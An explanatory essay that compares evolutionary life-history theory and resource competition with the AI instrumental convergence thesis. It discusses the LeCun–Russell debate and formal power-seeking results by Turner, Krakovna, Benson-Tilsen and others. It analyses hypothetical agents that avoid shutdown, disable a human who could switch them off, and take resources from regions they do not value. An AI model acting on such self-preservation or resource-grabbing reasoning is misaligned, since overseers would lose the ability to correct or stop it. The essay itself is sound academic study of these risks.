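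Life-history theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that explains such differences. Its starting point is that time and energy are limited, so an organism that spends more on reproducing now has less left for growth and survival. Suppose a fish can put everything into breeding this year, have 6 offspring and die. Or it can hold back, have 3 offspring now, and survive with probability q to have 6 more next year, after which it dies. Holding back gives more offspring on average if

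3 + 6q > 6, which means q > 0.5

If the fish has a 40 per cent chance of surviving, holding back gives it an average of 5.4 offspring, and selection favours fish that breed once and die. If the chance is 60 per cent, the average rises to 6.6, and selection favours fish that protect themselves. A long and dangerous journey between the sea and the breeding ground lowers q, which makes a single all-out effort more worthwhile.

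More generally, suppose a fish could have B offspring this year by putting everything into breeding, or b this year by holding back and F next year if it survives. Holding back produces more offspring on average when the chance of survival, q, is greater than (B − b)/F, which is the number of offspring given up now divided by the number it could have next year. If older fish were larger and had 8 offspring in their second year instead of 6, a survival chance above 37.5 per cent would be enough. In a growing population, next year's offspring count for less because those born earlier can start breeding sooner. If the population grows by 20 per cent a year and second-year fish have 6 offspring, q has to exceed 60 per cent.

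Some animals also die for relatives, who carry many of the same genes. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, because its barbed sting stays in the skin. Worker bees seldom reproduce, so a worker that dies defending the colony can pass on more of its genes through its mother's other offspring than one that flies away.

The salmon is comparable to an artificial agent whose only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee. Once the agent has delivered the cup, surviving does nothing for its goal, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. In both cases, self-preservation is a means, and it loses its value when there is nothing left for it to achieve.

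But the agent may not be certain that its task is done. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck that all 32 met the specification, as long as doing so had no downside for it and no other action had a higher expected utility. Suppose the coffee agent is 99 per cent sure that it delivered the right drink and could raise this to 99.9 per cent by staying on for ten minutes to check. If success is worth 1 to the agent, checking adds 0.009 to its expected utility. It will accept being switched off at once if staying on lowers its utility by 0.01, but will prefer to stay on if there is no penalty for doing so.

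The salmon makes no such calculation. When biologists say "a means to reproduction," they mean that the salmon's tendencies exist because they led its ancestors to leave more offspring. They are not describing what the salmon wants. In the terms used for AI, reproduction need not be any animal's final goal. Many people enjoy food and sex and fear death but choose to have no children. A hungry person may well want food for its own sake, although hunger evolved because eating helped people's ancestors reproduce.

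### When selection favours needing less

Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, gave Lotka's remark about economical organisms a precise counterpart in ecology. He set out a theory of how species compete by consuming the same things, and based his classification of resources on microeconomics. He defined a resource as something that a population consumes and that, over some range of availability, makes the population grow faster when there is more of it. Beyond that range, more may not help, and high levels of some resources slow growth. Unlike a consumer, who can leave unwanted money unspent, an alga cannot always keep out a nutrient that has become toxic.

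In the simplest case, several species depend on one scarce nutrient. Each grows at a rate f(R) that depends on the amount of nutrient available, R, and dies at a rate m. Its population holds steady when f(R) = m, and ecologists call that nutrient level R*. *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity* (Tilman 1999) describes R* as the level to which a species reduces the nutrient when it grows alone and reaches a steady population. The species with the lowest R* should displace the others, because it can still grow at nutrient levels where they decline.

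Suppose two algae both die at a rate of 0.1 a day. At nutrient level R, the thrifty one grows at a rate of R/(9 + R) and the fast one at 2R/(57 + R). When R is 100, the fast alga gains 1.17 a day after deaths and the thrifty one only 0.82. As they multiply, they use up the nutrient. When R falls to 3, the fast alga stops growing, but the thrifty one still gains 0.15 a day and keeps lowering the nutrient level. When R reaches 1, the thrifty alga grows only as fast as it dies, while the fast one shrinks by 6 to 7 per cent a day and eventually disappears.

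Organisms with very modest needs can still form a population that leaves almost nothing for others. The alga that needs less of the nutrient reduces it to a level of 1, whereas its rival would have left 3. Tilman expects a better competitor to leave less of the resource unused and the community as a whole to produce more. Similarly, a machine that runs on little power will not necessarily stop after acquiring few resources.

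The prediction has done fairly well in tests. According to *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, about 75 per cent of the tests in one meta-analysis supported the theory, and 23 of 25 studies of phytoplankton strongly supported it. But the meta-analysis found only 42 well-designed tests, most of them in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* still describes direct empirical studies of this approach as rare.

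### Does a machine need to have evolved?

If the wish to survive comes from natural selection, a machine that did not evolve might not have it. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* article. They wrote that intelligence is an ability to pursue goals and does not supply the goals. In animals it evolved because it helped them survive and reproduce, so we are used to seeing intelligence and the will to survive together. AI systems did not evolve this way, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

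Zador and LeCun also argue that the urge to dominate is related more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. They point out that female Asian elephants are very intelligent but live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males fight over access to mates, and that orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), likewise objects that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. According to *The Selfish Machine*, optimists conclude from such arguments that people might have reason to fear an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not one that they made themselves.

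Some people use evolution to argue the opposite. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. This is a poor summary of evolution, since many organisms survive without deceiving anyone. It also would not tell us whether a machine wants to survive.

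The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun that a machine does not need a survival instinct to protect itself. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in operation because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". In an online exchange that followed the 2019 article, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell illustrated this with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. There is some chance that a human will switch it off first, but it can press a button that disables the human. The best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though nobody gave the agent any fear or hatred.

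Zador asked why disabling the human should be the best policy, since other people might retaliate. Let p be the chance that the human switches off the agent before it fetches the coffee, and r the chance that pressing the button to disable the human makes the agent fail in some other way. The agent succeeds with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 − r if it presses it, so it presses only if r is smaller than p. Russell's model sets r at zero. If p is 1 per cent and r is 5 per cent, the agent does better to leave the human alone. Russell's result is therefore correct for his model but, as Zador objected, can fail when the model changes. In both cases the agent's interest in staying on comes from its goal, so Russell's one example is enough to show that this interest does not require evolution.

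LeCun's replies mostly accept this. He said the robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee, which is what Russell's argument implies if the agent is sure it has finished. He also said designers would add safeguards to the objective, just as carmakers fit brakes. If the agent receives a penalty of h for harming a person, it presses the button only when p − r is greater than h, so in this model a large enough penalty stops it. Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, and cited Facebook's past practice of maximising clicks. LeCun thought that example showed people noticing a mistake and correcting it. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that they disagreed about whether people could deal with faulty objectives and how much risk was acceptable. By then the argument was about engineering and had little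 to do with where self-preservation comes from. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, often agreed with Russell and Bengio but thought the discussion was confused enough to disorient a newcomer.

LeCun claimed that instrumental goals affect behaviour much less than hardwired ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. That may be true of animals, most of which cannot plan far ahead, but it does not follow for an agent that chooses by expected utility. In Russell's example, if pressing the button carries no penalty, the agent gains exactly p by pressing it, which is tiny if the human is unlikely to intervene and very large if the human is almost certain to.

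This also supports Bostrom's objection to comparing AI drives to hunger and fear. Hunger can remain strong in someone who has decided to fast, and it can fade after a meal even if more food would be useful. By contrast, an agent keeps pursuing an instrumental goal while doing so is still useful, however much it has already acquired, and drops the goal when it sees that the goal no longer helps.

### Selection over generations and planning from a goal

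The biological and AI arguments both treat survival and resources as means, and both weigh what an agent gives up now against what it could achieve later. The inequality for the fish would also apply to a machine that could either finish 6 tasks by running itself to destruction or finish 3 and have a chance q of finishing 6 more. A biologist would not be surprised that a machine protects itself only sometimes.

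Selection and planning do this weighing differently. Selection works through births and deaths that have already happened, so organisms can only inherit responses that helped their ancestors. If someone removed every danger from a salmon river and q rose to 0.9, the salmon would still die after spawning for many generations to come, and this would change only if some of them carried heritable differences that let them survive. A planner that learned of the change could act on it the same day. Unlike the dodo, it could also avoid a danger that none of its kind had ever met.

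The two processes also have different requirements. Selection needs a population whose members reproduce and pass on their traits, but it needs no foresight, so it works even on bacteria. A single machine with no ancestors or descendants can plan, provided it has a goal and some idea of what its actions will lead to. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that language models have no interests of their own because nothing in them depends on differential replication, in which some variants leave more copies than others. This is a reason to doubt the biological argument for AI self-preservation, unless training or competition between developers works like natural selection. It does not affect Russell's coffee machine argument, which depends on planning. Boudry also objects that stories of AI domination assume autonomous agents with unified goals. This objection is more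 relevant to Russell, because a machine without some such goal has nothing to plan for.

The two theories also describe different kinds of convergence. Limpets, lions and honeybees have different ways of life, but they all succeed under selection by the same standard, how many copies of their genes they leave. Biologists therefore explain how one standard leads to similar means in many environments. Bostrom claims that many different final goals lead to similar means, including goals that would never help anything reproduce, such as counting grains of sand. Lotka's and Vermeij's work does not imply this.

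Zador and LeCun's objection is a useful test of whether the AI thesis restates the biology of survival. If the thesis were only the biology of survival applied to machines, pointing out that machines did not evolve would refute it. That point does not refute Russell's argument, which relies on an agent choosing the best means to a given end rather than on evolution. His argument is therefore much closer to the economics of choice than to natural selection.

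## The case that the AI version says something new

Russell's coffee machine has a reason to stay switched on, but the example covers only one agent with a single goal in a small model. The instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals, and Omohundro and Bostrom supported it with informal arguments and examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about which actions are best for most of the goals an agent could have in a given environment. The paper is partly a reply to critics such as LeCun and Zador, who suspect that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine machines as people.

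The theorems show that a tendency to keep options open, and so to avoid shutdown, follows from the layout of the environment. They do not assume that the agent likes wealth, can trade in a market or has an evolutionary past. Similarly, if one road out of a village leads to a single farm and the other leads to the rest of the country, most journeys begin on the second road, even though the travellers want to go to different places and none of them cares about roads.

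### Markov decision processes

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee machine. Such a process has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions it can take in each. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached the present state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives every time it is in that state.

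A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now and at every later step totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. At γ = 0.5, the same rewards total 2.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy yields the highest possible discounted total reward. Suppose a robot can stay in a room that gives a reward of 0.3 per step, or spend one step in a corridor that gives no reward to reach a room that gives 0.4 per step. If γ is the discount factor, staying is worth 0.3/(1 − γ). Leaving is worth 0.4γ/(1 − γ), because the higher rewards start one step later. The optimal policy is to leave if γ is above 0.75 and to stay if it is below.

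Turner and colleagues fix the states, actions and transitions and let the reward function vary, whereas researchers who train AI systems with rewards normally fix the reward function and look for a good policy. The reward function stands for the agent's final goal, so varying it lets them study what agents with different goals would do in the same surroundings.

### Reachable futures and POWER

From any given state, each policy leads to a particular future. The paper describes a future by the number of times the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. If f(s) is that number for state s, the value of the policy is

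V = Σ f(s) × R(s), added up over all states s

An agent that has shut down for good has only one possible future, in which it stays off, while an agent at a junction has several. The environment alone determines which futures are available, and the agent's goal determines which of them is best.

In the paper's running example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to a pair of states. The agent can stay in the first indefinitely but can only pass through the second. The right exit leads to another pair, and the agent can stay in either state.

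To measure how much an agent can do from a state, Turner and colleagues work out how well it would do, on average, with a random goal. They call this measure POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best policy from state s for one reward function, and the average is taken over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step.

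Suppose the reward of each state is independent of the others and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The terminal state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right-hand states have a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws, because the agent can settle in the better of two states. On the left, the agent can only pass through one of the states. If that state is the better one, the agent can collect its reward only every other step. A very patient agent there averages 7/12 overall.

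The highest of k draws averages k/(k + 1), so extra options soon add very little. A second option raises the average by 1/6, but a tenth raises it by only 1/110. An agent with random goals of this kind benefits from every new option, but once it has nine, it has little reason to give up much for a tenth.

### A vote among shuffled goals

POWER depends on the distribution of goals one averages over. If an agent were certain to want only the terminal state, that state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore also used a counting argument to get a result that does not depend on choosing one distribution.

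Permuting a reward function assigns the same rewards to different states, and the set of all reward functions produced this way is its orbit. For any member of the orbit that makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right strictly better. After the swap, the agent can earn on the right anything it could previously earn on the left, and it can earn no more on the left than it could previously earn on the right.

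Two different reward functions stay different when both undergo the same swap, so each one that favours left has a partner of its own that favours right. Within any orbit, therefore,

number of shuffles favouring right ≥ number of shuffles favouring left

The authors compare this to a vote among the shuffles, in which left can tie but never win. On the right, the agent can stay in either state, which gives it a future with no counterpart on the left, so right wins outright in some orbits.

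This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper, and it is weaker than the everyday meaning because a tie is enough. It also does not require uncertainty about the agent's goal, since someone who knows exactly which reward function an agent has can still shuffle it and count.

### Ten end states, one of them shutdown

Suppose an agent can reach any of ten end states equally easily and will stay in whichever it picks. One of them is shutdown. If the ten rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so a state other than shutdown is best in 90 per cent of cases.

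Counting the possible assignments of rewards gives the same figure. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to ten states, and 362,880 of them, or one in ten, put the highest reward on shutdown. If the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose freely receives an average reward of 10/11 per step, or about 0.91, while one that is switched off receives an average of 0.5.

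By this calculation, the agent is just as unlikely to end up in any other particular state, such as standing in the exact centre of a room, as it is to end up shut down. Shutdown differs because the agent cannot pass through it on the way to another state, as it could pass through the centre of a room. If its best end state is one of the other nine, it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and dies if they touch a ghost. They keep the game's rules but ignore its usual score. When a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man on the left, going right is best for most reward functions, because a player who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes.

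The 90 per cent figure depends on treating shutdown as a single state. An agent's goal may concern what happens after it is off, such as whether its owner has had coffee. If the modeller split shutdown into nine states, according to what the agent leaves behind, there would be nine shutdown states and nine other end states, and some form of shutdown would be best half the time.

### Comparing options that do not overlap

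POWER closely resembles work in economics by Kreps and Nehring, who also averaged the value of the best available choice over many possible tastes. Turner and colleagues cite turnpike theory and the repeated evolution of flight as precedents for the idea of convergence.

The counting argument is a better candidate for something new. The proof about budgets and Kreps's first condition both compare a set of options with a smaller set inside it. At the junction, neither set of options contains the other. An agent that goes right gives up everything on the left. For some goals this is a serious loss, so not every agent does better by going right, and the proof about budgets does not apply.

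Turner and colleagues can compare two sets of outcomes even when the larger does not include the smaller, because the larger contains a copy of the smaller made up of different outcomes. Shutdown usually calls for this kind of comparison. The outcomes open to a running agent do not include being off, so the proof that a larger budget never hurts is not enough to show that most goals favour staying on.

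The economist's proof applies to each consumer separately, whereas the counting argument allows any particular agent to be an exception. Predicting what an agent will do also requires an assumption about how likely the different shuffles are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles are likelier than others because designers try to choose good reward functions, but they think it may still be hard to choose a reward function that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow are among those who doubt that such reasoning supports strong predictions about real agents.

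### What the theorems assume

The agent has to follow an optimal policy in an environment with finitely many states and actions, and it must always know which state it is in. A poker player who cannot see the other hands does not meet the last condition, and neither do most robots. The paper also notes that in complicated environments, even policies that outperform people are rarely optimal.

The theorem also requires the environment to have the right symmetries. The futures available after one action must include an exact copy of those available after the other, with the same probabilities. Chance can break this symmetry, as when Pac-Man's ghosts move at random. A player who dies now gets one particular final screen for certain, but one who survives may be unable to guarantee any particular screen. The certain future then has no copy among the uncertain ones, so the theorem does not apply,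 although surviving may still be the better choice for most goals.

The result about end states also assumes an extremely patient agent. The theorem sets γ to 1, so only the long-run average reward matters and a one-off loss of any size makes no difference. The chess robot stopped at 125 computers because of the loss involved in acquiring more, and the theorem ignores that loss. With discounting, the loss matters again. If staying on would bring an extra reward of 0.1 a step for ever, an agent with γ = 0.99 would accept a one-off loss of up to 10 to stay on, but one with γ = 0.9 would accept no more than 1. An agent with γ = 0 looks only at the next state, so going left and going right are equally likely to be best for it.

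Even where the theorems apply, the best action can be the one that leads to less POWER. In a simple case, an agent starts in the first of five states in a row, the last of which is shutdown. It can stay in any state or move forward, but it can never go back. Moving on from the first state gives up an option, so with uniform rewards a very patient agent's POWER falls from 5/6 to 4/5. Yet moving on is best for 80 per cent of random goals, because the best state usually lies further along. The agent will still end up somewhere other than shutdown in 80 per cent of cases. In an example from the paper, a route with a POWER of 3/4 is best for only a third of random goals, and a route with a POWER of 2/3 is best for the rest.

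The theorems do not show that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner and colleagues conjecture this about very patient agents, extrapolating from their results. They write that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others, and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems also do not cover Omohundro's drive to preserve one's goals, because each agent's reward function is fixed.

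Keeping options open can also make an agent more careful. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, since the agent can still break it later but cannot restore it once broken.

### Resources from regions the agent ignores

An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), does have theorems about resources. It models a universe divided into regions. In each region the agent can take various actions, some of which require certain resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares examine what happens in a region the agent does not care about at all.

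The paper shows that the agent will not leave such a region alone if it contains a "cheap lunch", a plan that yields new resources and gives back whatever it uses along the way. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels take energy to make but later return it. If the new resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

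The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little. Let u be the best result it can get elsewhere without the region's resources, u′ a better result that those resources would make possible, and Δ the most that the state of the region can matter to it. Then every optimal strategy takes from the region if

u′ > u + Δ

If u is 100 and u′ is 130, the agent takes the resources whenever Δ is less than 30. With a larger Δ, the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

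"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates the result with a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt out. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 takes one unit. Suppose there are two regions of four bits, and the agent cares only about the first, where every bit is 0. If it uses only the first region, it must burn one bit for every bit it changes, so it ends up with two 1s. If it burns the second region instead, it gets four. If it also cared about the second region, it would still burn or set to 1 nearly every bit there, which might be no better for the inhabitants.

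Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result is close to the economists' proof about budgets, since extra resources in their model only add to the set of feasible strategies. They write that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's arguments obvious. They wanted to state his assumptions precisely enough to test objections against them. Economists also have a long-standing theory of externalities, the costs that people impose on others and have no reason of their own to consider, such as a factory's pollution of a river.

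One such objection is that AI systems would cooperate with people because trade benefits both sides. In the model, the agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking would. Another objection is that there is plenty of energy elsewhere in space. The paper replies that the agent would still use a nearer source, even if a richer one existed elsewhere, unless using the nearer one took more resources than it yielded.

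The model is very idealised. The agent knows what every action will lead to and always finds the best plan, however long the search takes. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely, as a point after which its actions have no effect.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It assumes instead that they are retargetable, meaning that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. The settings might be its utility function or the rewards its developers use in training.

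They explain the idea with a version of Pac-Man that has three possible outcomes: dying now, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximises utility dies in two of the six possible orders and eats a fruit in the other four. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns each order that leads to death into two that lead to a fruit.

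In general, suppose n swaps each turn a setting that leads to the first kind of outcome into one that leads to the second, and the resulting settings are all different. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the second kind as to the first. In the ten-state example n is 9, which gives the 90 per cent directly. The earlier vote guaranteed only that shutdown could not win.

An agent can be retargetable without maximising anything. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include an agent that picks an outcome at random, and one that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and dies only if the number is 1. A program that always goes left, whatever its settings, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it.

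This generality weakens the link to instrumental goals. Averaged over the six orders of utilities, the maximiser dies a third of the time, because death is one of three outcomes. The same is true of a less ambitious agent that picks at random between the outcomes worth at least 4, and of one that ignores utility and picks any outcome at random. The last agent survives two times in three without choosing survival as a means to anything. The theorem therefore explains why many kinds of agent would end up in the larger set of outcomes, but that is not always because they have reasons to get there.

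The tendency also depends on what the settings describe. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game about exploring a temple full of traps, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it moves down. If the settings assign a reward to each move, at least four times as many of them lead to another move as to moving down, so the player usually dies. If they assign rewards to what the player eventually sees, most of them lead to moving down, because a living player can see much more.

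Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training tends to make agents more retargetable, meaning that changing the reward can steer them toward more outcomes. DQN, an older learning algorithm, fails to find its way out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the reward cannot make it leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more widely, so changing the reward probably could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training improves, changing the reward will also be able to steer agents toward real-world outcomes that require power.

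### Goals that fit the training

Developers try to use training to make an agent much more likely to have some goals than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether the counting argument still holds when training does this. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function. This function may differ from the one the developers used in training. They consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and call these the training-compatible goals.

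An experiment with the game CoinRun shows why more than one goal can fit the same training. Researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent enters a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. Its behaviour in training doesn't depend on the rewards of the states it can now reach, so swapping those rewards gives another goal that fits the training. They can therefore apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. If there are n states that the agent could return to often enough, it avoids shutdown for at least a fraction n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. With nine such states, the fraction is again at least 90 per cent.

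"Often enough" means that the discounted number of visits must be greater than 1, since the agent enters the shutdown state only once. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach a state where it can then stay. This counts as about 3.9 visits at γ = 0.9, so the state is included, but only about 0.004 at γ = 0.5, so it is excluded. A less patient agent therefore has fewer states that count, which lowers the guaranteed fraction.

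The result depends on two assumptions that are easy to doubt. The first is that none of the states the agent can now reach, including shutdown, appeared in training, so the result does not cover an agent trained to shut down on request. The second is that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit its training. In practice, a learning system may strongly favour some of them, such as goals that apply to new situations in the same way as to familiar ones. Krakovna and Kramar list both assumptions as simplifications they would like later work to relax.

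The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a result about shutdown that does not depend on counting goals, which Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that anyone presses it, or press the button itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are not circular and that it does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. The agent will then try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects to follow a press. This generalises Russell's example to any agent that meets the conditions, but one has to know the agent's preferences to predict whether it will prevent the press or press the button.

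### Turner's reservations

Turner at first drew alarming conclusions from the theorems. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner also estimated about a 70 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course.

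The dissertation also puts an idea related to POWER to practical use. In a method called attainable utility preservation, an agent earns reward for its task but loses reward for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. In simple grid worlds, this made agents avoid damaging side effects even when the other goals were random. Measuring how well an agent could achieve goals it does not have can therefore be useful to engineers, whether or not the theorems predict how advanced AI will behave.

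Turner now thinks that the focus on optimal policies is misleading. In the original theorems the agent maximises its reward function, but in modern training reward mainly determines how strongly each experience changes the network, which doesn't necessarily make reward the network's goal. Turner and Tadepalli make the same point in a footnote, and warn that they use "reward function" loosely when they treat it as a description of a trained agent's goals.

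The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a related objection in an online exchange. He argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation, so it was a different phenomenon from intelligence and not a simplified version of it. Turner replied that physicists start with a spherical cow and then add the details that matter. Ngo answered that some simplifications make people understand the real thing less well. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that failing to listen to him had made the work much less useful.

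Turner has also come to distrust a kind of argument that resembles the vote. Some people argue that AI systems will probably learn to scheme against their developers, because more of the possible goals that fit the training would lead to scheming than to honesty. The same kind of counting gives the wrong prediction for a neural network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. Almost all of the functions that answer those problems correctly give wrong answers to most others, so counting functions suggests that the network will not learn to add, but in practice such networks do. The number of functions of each kind does not show which kind training will find, and the same may be true of goals.

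Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose between plans by their outcomes, such as how many diamonds each plan would produce. He prefers the 2022 version because it has some chance of applying to realistic agents and training methods.

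## Does allowing any goal whatever add content?

Two shoppers with exactly opposite tastes both gain from a larger budget, and so would a machine that wanted only to count sand. Economists prove this for every utility function over baskets of goods, including ones that no shopper has ever had. Consumer theory therefore already allowed the strange goals that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis draws attention to. If allowing any goal adds content to the older theory, it must do so through claims about what would serve most possible goals, such as the claim that avoiding shutdown would serve nine in ten random goals.

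A claim about most goals needs a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each group of goals gets. There are infinitely many possible goals, so nobody can simply count them. Whether the claim is true can depend on how much weight the exceptions get. The proof about budgets needs no measure because it has no exceptions.

### Who is unsure of the goal

POWER starts from a quantity that Turner and colleagues call average optimal value. With f for the agent's visits to each state and r for the rewards, it is

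E[max f·r]

The maximum is over the futures the agent can reach, and E is the average over reward functions. The value that Kreps gave to a menu A was

V(A) = Σ μ(s) max u_s(x)

Both formulas find the best available option for each possible goal and then average the results.

| | Value of a menu | Average optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| What is available | items on the menu | futures the agent can reach |
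| What varies | the person's later taste | the reward function |
| What the weights describe | the person's own uncertainty | an observer's uncertainty |

They differ in the last row. Kreps's diner books a restaurant without knowing what they will want to eat, whereas Turner's agent has one reward function throughout, and only the observer is unsure which one it is.

Suppose the restaurant that serves both fish and steak is further away, which lowers the diner's utility by 1. An undecided diner still goes there, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the fish restaurant's average of 6.8. Suppose instead that the diner already knows what they want, but a friend doesn't and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is fish. The friend still calculates a higher average value for the larger menu, 9 against 6.8. But a diner who wants fish will go to the fish restaurant, which is worth 10 to them,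 so there is a 60 per cent chance that the diner picks the smaller menu. An agent that knows its goal gains nothing from options it will never use, and an observer who predicts its choices from averages can be wrong more often than right.

Turner's dissertation considers a machine in the same position as Kreps's diner, an agent that will learn its reward function only later. Until then, its best plan balances average reward against the POWER it will have when it finds out. For example, a household robot waiting for instructions should wait where it could carry out many different ones. Once the instructions arrive, it has this reason to keep its options open only if it is still unsure what the task will require.

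Averaging over goals also raises a problem of units. If we multiply all of an agent's rewards by ten, it behaves as before, but its goal counts ten times as much in the average. Suppose one goal gives a reward of 1 in state X only, another gives a reward of 1 in state Y only, and the two are equally likely. Each state then has an average value of 0.5 per step. If we measure the first goal's rewards on a scale ten times as large, the average for X rises to 5, although neither agent behaves differently. Kreps's weights have the same defect. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) removes it by letting choices among menus depend on outside information. That remedy does not help with Turner's formula, because the observer sets the weights and the agent's choices do not depend on them. The vote among shuffled goals avoids the problem by counting how many goals favour an action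 instead of adding up how much reward the action would gain under each.

Economists have also studied the observer's problem. In the random utility models that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, commuters know whether they prefer the bus or the car, but the researcher doesn't. The researcher therefore treats their utilities as random and works out what share of commuters will choose each. Turner's observer is in the same position, but has no record of past choices like the one McFadden used to estimate the distribution of commuters' tastes, and gives equal weight to every shuffle of the rewards.

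### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney asks what a random agent is likely to choose, using a more general model than Turner's. The agent moves through a decision tree with finitely many branches. At some points it chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow assigns a probability to each outcome, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power in a position that lets it bring about a wider range of lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility can be any function of the final outcomes. It need not be a sum of rewards collected along the way.

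A random goal is a utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment of utilities more or less likely;
- every region of possible utility functions has some probability;
- the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, because an agent with that utility function would in effect have no goals.

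Tarsney deliberately assumes no more than this. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent or spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney then defines four ways for one position to give more power than another and proves how strongly convergent each one is.

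| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other offers, and more | strict |
| Interiority | every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | a copy of the other's lotteries with outcomes relabelled, and more | weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | strict |

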